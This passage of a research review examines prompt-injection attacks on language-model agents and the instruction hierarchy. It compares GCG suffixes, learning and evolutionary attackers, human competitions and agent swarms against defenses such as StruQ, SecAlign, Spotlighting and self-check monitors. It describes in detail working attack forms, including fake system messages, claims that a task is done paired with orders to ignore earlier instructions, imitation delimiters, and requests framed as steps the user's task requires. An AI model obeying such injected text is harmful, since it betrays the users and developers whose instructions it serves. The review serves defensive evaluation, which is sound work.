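With 51 such mixtures, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts, so keeping the training process secret does little to protect an open-weight model.

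To test an attacker who doesn't know the user's prompt, Yang and colleagues optimized one suffix for ten prompts at once. Against the same defended Llama-3, it worked on 75.3% of 198 other prompts, while a suffix from ordinary GCG worked on none. Without using the weights of Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended model that Meta had released, they tried the same suffix on it and succeeded 63.9% of the time. But that model is closely related to the defended Llama-3, since it was built on Llama 3.1 with an improved version of SecAlign. Suffixes found on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on it. Transfer is therefore a serious risk for a model with a public relative, but these results give little reason to expect it for a commercial model without one.

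The gradients may also matter less than the name GCG suggests. On 50 prompts, Pandya and colleagues compared the usual search with one that picked replacement tokens at random but still calculated their true losses. With the same number of steps and candidates, the two reached about the same loss on average. If this holds more widely, an attacker needs the probability of the target reply rather than the weights, and some services reveal such probabilities. The attacker would still need very many queries.

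Limited access can also make a defense look better than it is, because it restricts the defense's own testers too. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4o mini to follow the instruction hierarchy. Chen and colleagues could reach the model only through OpenAI's service, so they couldn't run optimized attacks. A hand-written attack succeeded 1% of the time. *A Critical Evaluation* reports scores of 68% and 75% on the two benchmarks for a different hand-written attack, which claimed that the task was complete and ordered the model to ignore earlier instructions. Chen and colleagues had placed the injection in a tool's output, but the later study does not specify which role carried it. If the developer's task and the injection arrived in the same user message, the model had no difference in rank to enforce, and the higher scores would be weak evidence about the hierarchy.

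### Whether a meaningless suffix forges authority

GCG's loss depends only on how likely the model is to give the target reply, so a successful suffix doesn't have to imitate anyone. It might make the model misidentify who sent the injected request, or give data too much priority. It might also push the model directly toward the word "Hacked" without the model following any instruction.

Some evidence suggests that the last explanation is incomplete. Yang and colleagues optimized a suffix on ten prompts, then tested it on 500 examples from SEP, which they chose because its injected requests and target replies vary. The suffix succeeded on 40% of them, so it seems to do more than force one word. A more direct check would delete the injected request and keep the suffix. If the model still gave the target reply, the attack would not depend on obedience. None of the three studies reports this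 check.

The attention results suggest that these attacks distract the model rather than impersonate an authority. Pandya and colleagues' attack draws attention to the injected request and away from everything else, including the delimiters that mark the request as data. Yang and colleagues did not optimize for attention, but their suffixes also shifted it from the user's prompt to the injection. A model that pays little attention to the delimiters can't use them to identify the sender. This may still be a failure of authority discrimination, but the attacker has caused it by obscuring the evidence of who sent the request.

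Chen and colleagues tested NeuralExec, an attack that optimizes a reusable wrapper to make a model obey any request placed inside it. Such a wrapper is more like a forged message header than a suffix optimized for a single prompt is. The attack succeeded on 2% to 63% of prompts against undefended models, on 0% to 16% with StruQ, and on none with SecAlign. The defenses thus worked better against the wrapper than against suffixes optimized for each prompt, although the wrapper was also less effective against undefended models.

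*A Critical Evaluation* provides the most direct evidence about forgery by testing imitation delimiters. Since the filter removes the reserved delimiters, the attacker searched the model's vocabulary for the ordinary tokens with the closest vectors and used them to make the request look like a genuine prompt. Zhan and colleagues' best substitute markers relied on the same kind of similarity. Without any further search, the imitation barely affected SecAlign on Llama-3. The same hand-written attack scored 4% and 13% with it and 6% and 14% without it. Adding the imitation to GCG raised the score from 24% to 46% on Open-Prompt-Injection and from 72% to 88% on MMLU-PI, though the second increase was only four more successes in 25 cases. The forged structure probably helped, but GCG's optimized string achieved most of the success on MMLU-PI without it.

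## Learning, searching and human attackers against published defenses

A gradient attack usually produces a string of tokens that no person would write, but attackers can also revise ordinary sentences. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses with such attackers. The developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient search only once, against a defense meant to stop harmful answers, because they consider such searches still too unreliable for language models.

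Four of the twelve defenses are relevant to authority because they are supposed to make a model follow a trusted party and ignore instructions in untrusted data. StruQ and Meta SecAlign rely on training. The other two change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted data to show the model where it came from, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that data.

### One loop and three kinds of attacker

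In every attack in the study, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate messages, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next batch. A learning attacker updates its own weights, a search program updates its stored candidates, and a person revises their idea of what to try.

The learning attacker is a language model without safety training, which receives the description of the defense from its developers' paper. It sends a candidate, sees the defended model's reply and a score, reflects on both, and tries again. A session lasts five rounds and counts for as much as its best score. Each sample (one task to attack) gets 32 independent sessions, or 160 candidates. A reinforcement-learning method called GRPO then compares the score $r_i$ of each session with those of the other sessions on the same sample:

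$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{32})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{32})}.$$

It changes the attacker's weights so that messages from sessions with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the rest less likely. Against StruQ, the score was the perplexity of the target reply, which equals $e^{L/m}$, where $L$ is the loss that GCG minimizes and $m$ is the number of tokens in the reply. So this attacker used the defended model's output probabilities but not its weights.

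The search program keeps its weights fixed and works like selective breeding. It stores candidate attacks in a grid, sorted by length and by how much they differ from one another, and keeps only the best one in each cell so that the collection stays varied. At each step it shows Gemini 2.5 Pro a sample of these candidates with their results and asks for eight improved versions. A second language model reads what the defended system did and rates each failure from 1 to 10, because a plain record of success or failure would give the program nothing to build on until its first success. The program may query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.

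### Defenses meant to separate instructions from data

In the StruQ test, the learning attacker could add a prefix to the untrusted data and tried to make the model print "Hacked". It succeeded in every case, though Nasr and colleagues don't say how many cases there were. They report that it impersonated a system-level prompt in most attempts. The example they print has a plain label naming the system, then ordinary advice to a helpful assistant, then a statement that the software handling the answer expects a certain word on the first line.

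StruQ's developers had also tested forged structure, and near-copies of its delimiters had worked at most 1% of the time. The learned forgery imitates a system message, whereas those forgeries imitated a finished answer followed by a new prompt. It also comes at the beginning of the data, whereas StruQ's training placed the injected instruction at the end. Either difference might explain the result. The technical excuse for printing the word might also explain it, since it could persuade a model even without the false label. Running the same attacks without the label would help to tell these explanations apart, but the study did not do this.

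Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever works first, so other approaches might also have succeeded even though most attacks impersonated the system. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that a different learning attacker's attacks clustered around two templates. When they trained a model on those attacks, the success rate of one family of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A learning attacker can therefore show that a defense has a weakness without giving much idea of how many others there are.

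Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained with an improved form of SecAlign. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search program reached 96% on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. For each combination of model and prompt-level defense, the next table gives the success rate of one fixed attack, followed by that of the search. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's tagged notice, which claims to come from the user.

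| Model | No added defense | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35%, then 100% | 28%, then 99% | 25%, then 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5%, then 96% | 1%, then 99% | 4%, then 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, then 100% | 28%, then 99% | 21%, then 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, then 75% | 0%, then 47% | 0%, then 69% |

SecAlign's training removed most of Llama's vulnerability to the fixed attack but almost none of its vulnerability to the search. The training did slow the attacker down, raising the median number of queries in a successful search from 14 to 37.

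Nasr and colleagues summarize their results on the two prompt-level defenses as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% is for Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed notice without it. With Gemini or the ordinary Llama, even the fixed notice succeeded more than 20% of the time. GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the 95%, because the search succeeded at most 69% of the time against either defense. Spotlighting seems to have helped this model, since the search succeeded 47% of the time with it and 75% with no defense. A gap of 28 points on 80 scenarios is too large for sampling error alone, but each scenario had only one search, and single searches vary a lot in their results. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini too.

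The other defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested on prompt injection did not do much better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got past three of four detectors (programs that screen text for injections) in at least 90% of scenarios and past the fourth in 71%. Attackers also beat two defenses that depend on keeping a secret from the attacker. The study left out systems that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because in most of the study's scenarios an injection could not have changed the plan.

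### More than 500 people

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge combined a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo. Participants wrote text that would appear in a tool's output, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read the text, and tried again. The organizers hid the names of the models and did not announce which challenges had a defense. Participants therefore adapted to the agent's behavior but not to the defense's design, which the learning attacker had been able to read about. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens.

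Participants beat every challenge. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. But only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with sandwiching, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do, so that combination would have seemed nearly perfect if judged only by the share of submissions that succeeded.

Counting submissions is also a poor way to compare defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, but Spotlighting didn't necessarily help the attackers. The scoring rule encouraged anyone with a working message to submit shorter and shorter versions of it, so one early discovery could produce many successes. People also put more effort into some challenges than others.

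The competition and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries each, and at least one person succeeded on every one. This is good evidence that the search missed working attacks, but weak evidence that a person is a better attacker than the program, because the search ran once on each scenario while up to several hundred people tried. If 100 people each had an independent 3% chance of solving a scenario, for example, at least one of them would solve it 95% of the time. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them solved 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two solved fewer than the program.

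### Trying harder or just trying more often

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a partial answer to the same question about programs, namely how much an attacker gains from revising a message and how much from having more chances. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who built StruQ.) The benchmark has 38,675 attacked web pages, and 32,187 of these contain injections that a browsing assistant encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Its fixed attacks therefore include messages that real attackers wrote, which is rare among test sets.

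The researchers tested seven models acting as browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, trying the original injection first. If it failed, one language model explained why and a second rewrote the injection. The second model could change the injection's wording, format and place on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. This process repeated until the attack succeeded or reached 64 attempts.

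The last column below is not from the study. It is a ceiling on what 64 attempts could achieve without any revision, if each attempt were a fresh injection of the same average quality as the originals. Let $p_t$ be the chance that such an injection works on task $t$, and $\bar p$ the average over the tasks. Then

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(1-(1-p_t)^{64}\right) \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^{64}.$$

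The left side is the expected share of tasks lost in 64 independent attempts. It equals the right side only if all tasks are equally hard. Otherwise it is smaller, because many attempts are wasted on easy tasks.

| Agent | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts | Ceiling without revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
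| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |

Repetition alone cannot explain the results for GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, so revision must have made the injections better. The original injections worked on GPT-5.5 in only five of the 1,024 tasks, so its starting rate is uncertain, but even the top of the 95% interval, 1.1%, would put the ceiling for repetition alone at about 52%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which rose from 4% to 94%, 64 fresh attempts without revision might have come close to the same result. The ceiling can be very loose, as the row for Sonnet 5 shows, and the real effect of repetition is probably well below it for every agent. Measuring that effect would require a run with 64 different unrevised injections per task.

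Attacks also succeeded much more often when they only had to change the agent's answer than when they had to change something in the application, such as a file or a message. The success rates were 81.43% and 28.52% of tasks against GPT-5.5, and 40.57% and 7.90% against Sonnet 5. The models were apparently more careful about actions than about answers. Both kinds of attack arrived through the same web page, so the page's lack of authority cannot explain the difference.

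### Fixed and adaptive rates from different tests

Two rates are weak evidence about adaptation if the tests also differ in other ways. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) tested two monitors that have a model check its own work. The input monitor checks, while the model is answering, whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If it does, the software discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor checks the completed draft against the higher-ranked instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

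On OpenAI's GPT-5.3, the better monitor in each test cut violations by 86% under fixed attacks and by 45% under adaptive ones. These figures come from different experiments, so the gap can't be attributed to adaptive attacks alone. The fixed test used IHEval's conflicts over rules such as casing or word counts, and the output monitor did best overall. The adaptive test used ten tasks from each of sixteen categories of IH-Challenge. In that test, the input monitor cut violations by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The attacker, the open model Gemma 4 31B, had eight attempts per task. It received the model's answers and a rough verdict, but not the protected instruction or the model's reasoning. A stronger attacker with more attempts might have reduced the protection further.

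In nearly all the adaptive attacks that succeeded despite the study's input monitor, the monitor had warned the model that the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, and the model broke the instruction anyway. The model failed to act on the ranking rather than to work out who was speaking. The output monitor failed at detection instead, approving most of the answers that broke the rules.

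He et al. trained small models to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's task. On Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks then succeeded 2.90% of the time and adaptive ones 2.92%, which suggests that adapting did not help the attackers. But the first rate comes from 420 cases and the second from 40. Running all six adaptive attacks on every case would have taken too many resources, so the researchers picked 40 cases that were vulnerable without any defense. These cases are harder to defend, which makes the adaptive test more demanding but also makes it hard to compare fixed and adaptive attacks on the older defenses they tested. On the same model, the best fixed attack on each of those defenses succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Some of that 20-point gap may come from the choice of cases, since fixed attacks would probably also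 do better on the vulnerable 40.

The selection rule also provides a baseline for judging the attackers. A case qualified only if at least one of six simple fixed attacks had worked on the undefended model, so anyone who tried those six in turn would have succeeded on all 40 cases. The six adaptive attacks did worse on the same model, averaging 32.1%, and an evolutionary search that follows Nasr and colleagues' settings reached 57.5%. The 2.92% success rate therefore represents seven successes in 240 attempts by fairly weak attackers. The evolutionary search, the most successful of them against the new defense, broke 3 of the 40 cases, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 20%.

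### A swarm of attackers and a harmless goal

By late 2026, some fixed collections of attacks no longer revealed much about the strongest models. Recent Gemini models fall for less than 1% of the attacks carried over from a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, asked in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) whether such low rates meant that models had become robust. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants something harmless but irrelevant to the user's request, so that reluctance to do harm would not be mistaken for robustness. For example, the user might ask for a tutoring session while the injected text tries to make the assistant record somebody's blood pressure.

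The attacker is a group of sixteen agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a different strategy, taken from a collection of attacks that had worked on an older Gemini model. The agents post notes for one another and can look up the best messages found so far. Each agent may test 20 messages per scenario, for a total of 320 tries. A try succeeds only if the attacked model's next step is the tool call the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details. The researchers switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models, so the results describe the models and not Google's products.

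With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm succeeded in these shares of scenarios:

| Attacked model | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust model, but the success rate of attacks on it more than doubled between 150 and 320 tries and showed no sign of levelling off. The rate also depended heavily on the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash as the attacker, no attack broke Argon within 150 tries in any of the 100 scenarios. A developer who tested Argon only with these older models would have reported perfect robustness. Letting Gemini 3.8 Flash read Argon's reasoning raised its success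 rate from 0% to 8%.

The difference between these rates and the competition's 1% can't be attributed to adaptation alone, because the goals also changed. In a separate trial with AgentDojo's mostly malicious goals, a swarm led by GLM-5.3 broke only 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had failed in 99 of 100 scenarios with harmless goals. That swarm had a weaker leader and only 25 tries, and Google's filters were on, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the goals either. Its result is consistent with Edelman and colleagues' finding that forgeries succeeded far more often with everyday requests than with AgentDojo's.

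### How much of this is forged authority

StruQ reports the only result here for which the researchers say most attacks posed as a higher authority. The monitor study is the next most relevant. Its attacker writes the user's message and has to make the model break a rule in the system message, so every success violates the instruction hierarchy. But the attacker could argue, plead or confuse the model without claiming to be anyone else. BrowseSafe++ lists claims of system authority as one of 24 types of attack, and the rates above combine all 24. The remaining results concern prompt injection in general.

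In those experiments, successful attackers often did not need a false sender. Nasr and colleagues print sixteen messages that their search program used successfully on AgentDojo. Two open with a heading that names the system, and one reads like a reminder the user wrote. Most of the others present the attacker's request as a step that the user's task requires, and cite an organizer, an administrator or a company policy as the authority for it. Kurakin and colleagues noticed something similar in the swarm. One advantage of Gemini 4 Argon over weaker attackers was its skill at making the unwanted tool call look like a source of data that the user's task needed. A model could correctly and confidently attribute such a message to the tool, and still make the call because it believed what the message said.

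In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that could forge authority but, in at least one case, did better without it. One of the defenses they tested labels the system prompt as top priority and the user's text as lower priority. The attacker got only minor leaks from it in 25 rounds of ten attacks, but extracted the secrets in round 247. Impersonating an authority was among the attacker's more than 40 strategies. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker got the entire prompt by asking for help with a piece of code, while demands in the name of an official audit got nothing. The result comes from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, and most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

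High success rates for general injection don't show that models will obey forged authority. A model that sends an email because a calendar entry made it sound necessary might still ignore a fake system message, and only a test with matched controls can show whether it does. The weakness of fixed attack lists applies much more readily to forged authority, because an attacker who learns from failures can switch to a form that the list leaves out, whatever the attacks contain. This seems to have happened to StruQ, whose developers had tested many imitations of its delimiters but not the kind of system message that the learning attacker ended up using.

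Low attack success rates also carry over to forged messages better than high ones. If an attacker who may write anything fails after hundreds of tries, any forgeries among those tries have failed too. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 320 tries in 66 of the 100 scenarios, which would be good evidence about fake system and user messages if the swarm is known to have tried them seriously. An evaluator could ensure this by assigning one of the eight teams to forged authority alone and reporting that team's successes separately.

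## One model tested with fixed forgeries, a trained attacker and paid attackers

Comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks often change the tasks, the model or the method of counting along with the attacker. The study that introduced IH-Challenge in March 2026 comes closer to a side-by-side test. Guo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini extra training in the instruction hierarchy. They tested the original and the trained version, GPT-5-Mini-R, on saved attacks, then paid people to try to break both. They also trained an attacker program against GPT-5-Mini-R.

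### Training against an attacker that probes the model

The training tasks come in four families. In the first, a system or developer message sets one rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding emoji. The second combines two to six of these rules, and the attacker wins by getting the model to break any of them. In the third, the model must find something in a message, such as the last city name, and report it in a rigid format. The fourth contains the harmless requests that are reworded to look forbidden, and the model is penalized for refusing them.

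In every family, the attacker writes the lower-ranked message. In the first three families, the Python grader checks only whether the reply follows the higher-ranked rule, so the researchers could write the grader before knowing what the attack would be.

The attacker is a language model without safety guardrails that is given the protected instruction. It tests drafts on the current version of the model in training. After each draft, it receives the result, some diagnostics and sometimes the model's reply. When its budget runs out, it submits one final message. The model in training answers this message several times, the Python program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the successful ones more likely.

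The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist during training because it tests them on a model that keeps improving. By the end, the model's reward had leveled off on the first two families, so more training against this attacker, with this budget, would have improved the model little on those families.

### Scores on the fixed tests

Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table gives some of the scores on fixed sets:

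| Fixed test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Password, user against system | 99% | 99% |
| Tensor Trust, user against system | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, user against developer | 76% | 91% |
| OpenAI's saved conversations, user against system | 84% | 95% |
| OpenAI's saved conversations, developer against system | 86% | 86% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public set that includes prompt injections | 88% | 91% |
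| OpenAI's internal prompt injection set | 44% | 100% |

The impersonation test, which puts a fake system message in the user's slot, is the most relevant to forged authority. The trained model had not seen these attacks before. Guo and colleagues plot a clear improvement on the test but give no numerical values.

The largest gain in the table is on the internal prompt injection set, where instructions hidden in tool output are meant to make an agent send malicious emails or do other harm. These instructions need not falsely claim authority. Training made no difference when a developer message conflicted with a system message. The model fell 14 points short of a perfect score there, and some of that shortfall may be errors by the language model that judges such conversations.

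OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), gives most of these scores, but for the two sets with prompt injections it reports only that the model improved. It mentions neither the trained attacker nor the paid ones, so someone who read only the announcement would not learn that people could still break the trained model.

### An attacker that learns while the model stays the same

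For the next test, Guo and colleagues froze GPT-5-Mini-R and trained the attacker. They started from a version of GPT-5 fine-tuned to remove its guardrails and rewarded it whenever the Python program found that GPT-5-Mini-R had broken a rule. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually in all three families it attacked. Guo and colleagues show this rate only as curves, and it depends on how long the attacker trains, so the experiment is better evidence that weaknesses remained than of how common they were.

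The researchers repeated the test with an output monitor, a second copy of the model that reads the conversation and rates how well the reply respects the hierarchy. With the monitor, the attacker improved more slowly and succeeded less often in every family. On the fixed sets, however, such add-ons had made GPT-5-Mini-R only slightly more robust while reducing its capability by a larger amount, and some had made it less robust. A developer who relied on the fixed sets might therefore have rejected a defense that hinders an attacker that learns.

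The attacker earns its reward whenever the model breaks a rule, whether or not the attacker pretends to be someone else. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes what attackers learned on an expanded version of these tasks. Early in training they used fake system messages that override the real one, and later they used stronger and more complex attacks, such as text imitating the model's own reasoning.

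Other successful attacks did not need a false sender. If the rule bans Unicode symbols, an attacker can ask for a reply in Chinese, which the grader reports as a violation. If the rule demands valid JSON, a request for dozens of nested levels can make the model produce mismatched brackets. A model could correctly identify the sender of these requests and still fail. Some of the trained attacker's gains against GPT-5-Mini-R may come from such requests, but Guo and colleagues do not break down its successes by type.

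### 127 people paid to succeed

The paid attackers were 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications ranging from a high school diploma to a PhD. Each worker received ten of 19 task types, each paired with one of three systems, and could revise their messages and try again. On top of base pay, each pairing carried a bounty of $30 per assigned worker, shared among those who succeeded. Most pairings had 17 workers and therefore a bounty of $510. Splitting the bounty rewarded effort on hard tasks and discouraged workers from sharing a successful attack, since each additional winner reduced the others' payment.

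| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a success | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The fall from 36.2% to 11.7% is far too large to be due to chance. The monitor's effect is less certain. There were 31 successes without the monitor and 19 with it, and a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 9.5 percentage points. This interval treats the tasks as independent, although the same workers and task types recur.

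Guo and colleagues do not define a "task", but the 271 tasks can't all be different types, because there are only 19 types. The numbers fit best if a task is one worker's assignment, which gives about 14 per type for each system. On that reading, 11.7% is the chance that a particular worker succeeds against GPT-5-Mini-R, rather than the chance that at least one worker does.

The study does not report how many of the 19 task types no worker beat. The 31 successes could all belong to two or three types that nearly every worker beat, or they could be spread over all 19. If each of the 14 workers had an independent 11.7% chance on every type, at least one would succeed on about 82% of the types. The corresponding figure with the monitor is about 64%. The real figures are probably lower because task types differ in difficulty. A developer would want to know them, since a deployed model faces many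 attackers.

### Whether repetition explains the result

With $K$ independent attempts that each have a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With the published rates and average numbers of attempts, this gives predicted rates of 39% for GPT-5-Mini, 19% for GPT-5-Mini-R and 8% for GPT-5-Mini-R with the monitor. The observed rates were 36.2%, 11.7% and 7.1%. The match looks like evidence that the workers gained little from seeing the model's replies and succeeded mainly because they had many tries.

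The comparison doesn't test whether later attempts were better than earlier ones, because the value of $p$ comes from the same attempts that the formula is supposed to explain and so already includes anything the workers learned. Suppose a worker's first 20 attempts have no chance of success and the next 13, written after studying the replies, have a 3.8% chance each. The average is 1.5% per attempt, and the chance of at least one success is about 40%. A worker who learned nothing and had a 1.5% chance every time would also have about a 40% chance. For small $p$, the formula is close to $1-e^{-pK}$, where $pK$ is the average number of successful attempts per task. The comparison therefore tests how evenly the successes are spread over the tasks.

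When some tasks are easier than others, the formula predicts too many successful attacks. Suppose each attempt against GPT-5-Mini-R has a 2.5% chance of success on 16% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average chance is still 0.4%, but 52 attempts per task would break only about 12% of the tasks, close to the observed 11.7%. The formula's 19% is too high because many attempts go to tasks that can't be broken. Differences in the number of attempts have a similar effect, since an extra attempt raises the chance of success less in a long series than in a short one.

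This matters most for predictions about larger budgets. With 500 attempts per task, the formula with a uniform 0.4% chance predicts that attackers would break 87% of the tasks. In the example with two kinds of task, which has the same average rate per attempt, they would never break more than 16%. Real tasks probably don't fall into two such distinct groups. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which studies attacks that try many variants of a prompt, notes that averaging over unequal success rates can produce a power law, in which the share of unbroken tasks falls much more slowly than the formula predicts.

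Workers who stop at their first success make few attempts on easy tasks. This lowers the average number of attempts, so the formula predicts too few successes. If every worker had stopped this way, GPT-5-Mini would have had 98 successes in about 8,900 attempts, or 1.1% per attempt. The formula would then predict about 30%, below the observed 36.2%.

However, the published rate is 1.5%. Some workers may have continued after succeeding, or the researchers may have averaged the rates for each task, but they don't say which. Whether the prediction is above or below the observed rate depends on how they calculated $p$, so we can't tell from the small differences between the two whether the workers learned.

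Comparing early attempts with late ones would not settle the matter either. By the thirtieth attempt, the workers have already succeeded at many of the easy tasks, so their success rate could decline even while they were improving.

### Equal tries with and without feedback

An experiment could separate the effect of repeated tries from the effect of feedback by giving two groups of attackers the same tasks and the same number of tries. One group would see the model's reply after each message, while the other would write all its messages without seeing any replies. Everyone would use all their tries, even after a success. The second group's success rate would show what repeated tries achieve without feedback, and the difference between the groups would show what feedback adds.

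A third group could send the same message repeatedly, because models usually choose their words partly at random and so can reply differently each time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend this control, with as many tries as the attack receives. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. A language model acting as judge counted no successes with one reply per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 replies each. The experiment tested refusal rather than recognition of authority, but it shows how much repetition alone can achieve.

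The group without feedback also needs to vary its tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over many tries is meaningful only if the tries are genuinely different, and recommends reporting how many distinct replies they produced.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether feedback helps an automated attacker on IH-Challenge's own tasks. The attacker, a language model with fixed weights, targeted a model from the GPT-5 series. It made independent tries in one condition and the same number of successive tries in the other, seeing the result of each before the next. Success rates rose with the number of tries in both conditions. In their plot, the rate was higher with feedback, and the gap widened as the number of tries increased. On these tasks, then, adapting to feedback helped the attacker more than repetition alone. The result doesn't show how much of the paid workers' success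 came from learning, since people may use feedback differently.

The attacker in the second condition also saw its own earlier messages, which may have helped it avoid repeating itself whatever the model had replied. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, tested these influences separately. (These are not the Zhang and colleagues who built IHEval.) Their trained attacker could place up to three prompt injections in an agent's tool outputs in each of 1,187 cases:

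| What the attacker saw | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Its earlier injections and the agent's behavior | 38.75% |
| Everything except the agent's latest behavior | 36.82% |
| A history taken from other tasks | 35.97% |
| Everything except its earlier injections | 35.80% |
| No history | 29.57% |

Removing all the feedback lowered the attacker's score by about 9 points. Giving it a history from the wrong tasks restored about 6 of them, even though that history contained no information about the current task. The attacker had trained with a history in view, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format of working without one. Any history may also prompt it to vary its attacks. The remaining 2.8 points are the best estimate of what it gained from reacting to this particular agent and task, but a difference that small in a single run could be chance. An attacker with only three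 tries also has little opportunity to use what it learns.

Feedback on one task can also help an attacker with later tasks. *SIR* (2026) compares attacks on agents that operate a computer, with ten rounds in each condition. In one condition, the attacker could also use strategies that the system had extracted from earlier failures, and these contributed to its success. The paid workers had a similar opportunity, because each had ten assignments and a trick learned on one task type could help with the next. An experiment that withheld feedback on only some of a worker's assignments would miss this benefit or let it carry over to the assignments without feedback, so each worker should stay in one condition throughout.

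### Two readings of the study

The study can be read as evidence that training against a program's attacks also helps a model resist human attackers. GPT-5-Mini-R was trained this way, and it also resisted people who could invent new attacks and were paid for succeeding. Their success rate fell by a factor of three per task and nearly four per attempt. Attempts rose from 33 to 52 per task, which Guo and colleagues attribute to greater effort. Some of the rise may have come from workers who would have stopped after a success but now had to continue.

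The model did not become robust by refusing everything. Its score on harmless requests made to look forbidden rose from 79% to 100%, although it had trained on similar requests, and its score on Tensor Trust's version of this test barely changed, from 91% to 90%. However, its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversation fell from 71% to 66%.

On the other reading, high fixed scores did not reveal the failures that remained. The trained model scored 100% on the internal injection set and 99% on Gandalf Password, but the workers still succeeded on 11.7% of their tasks. The injection set is a partly unfair comparison, because it hides its attacks in tool output while the workers attacked the rules in IH-Challenge. The training reward is a better comparison. The single-rule family contains exactly 19 task types, so the workers probably attacked the same kinds of task where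 the model's reward had stopped rising. People still found successful attacks there after an adaptive attacker with a limited budget had run out of them.

The two readings are compatible. The fixed sets correctly showed that training had helped, but they didn't reliably show how often a determined person would still succeed. They also didn't always show more robustness than the adaptive test. Measured per message, Tensor Trust's saved attacks succeeded 6% to 9% of the time against GPT-5-Mini-R, and the workers' attempts only 0.4%, though the workers had the advantage of being able to keep trying. The tasks differ, and a public collection may contain mostly polished attacks, while the workers' figure includes every failed draft.

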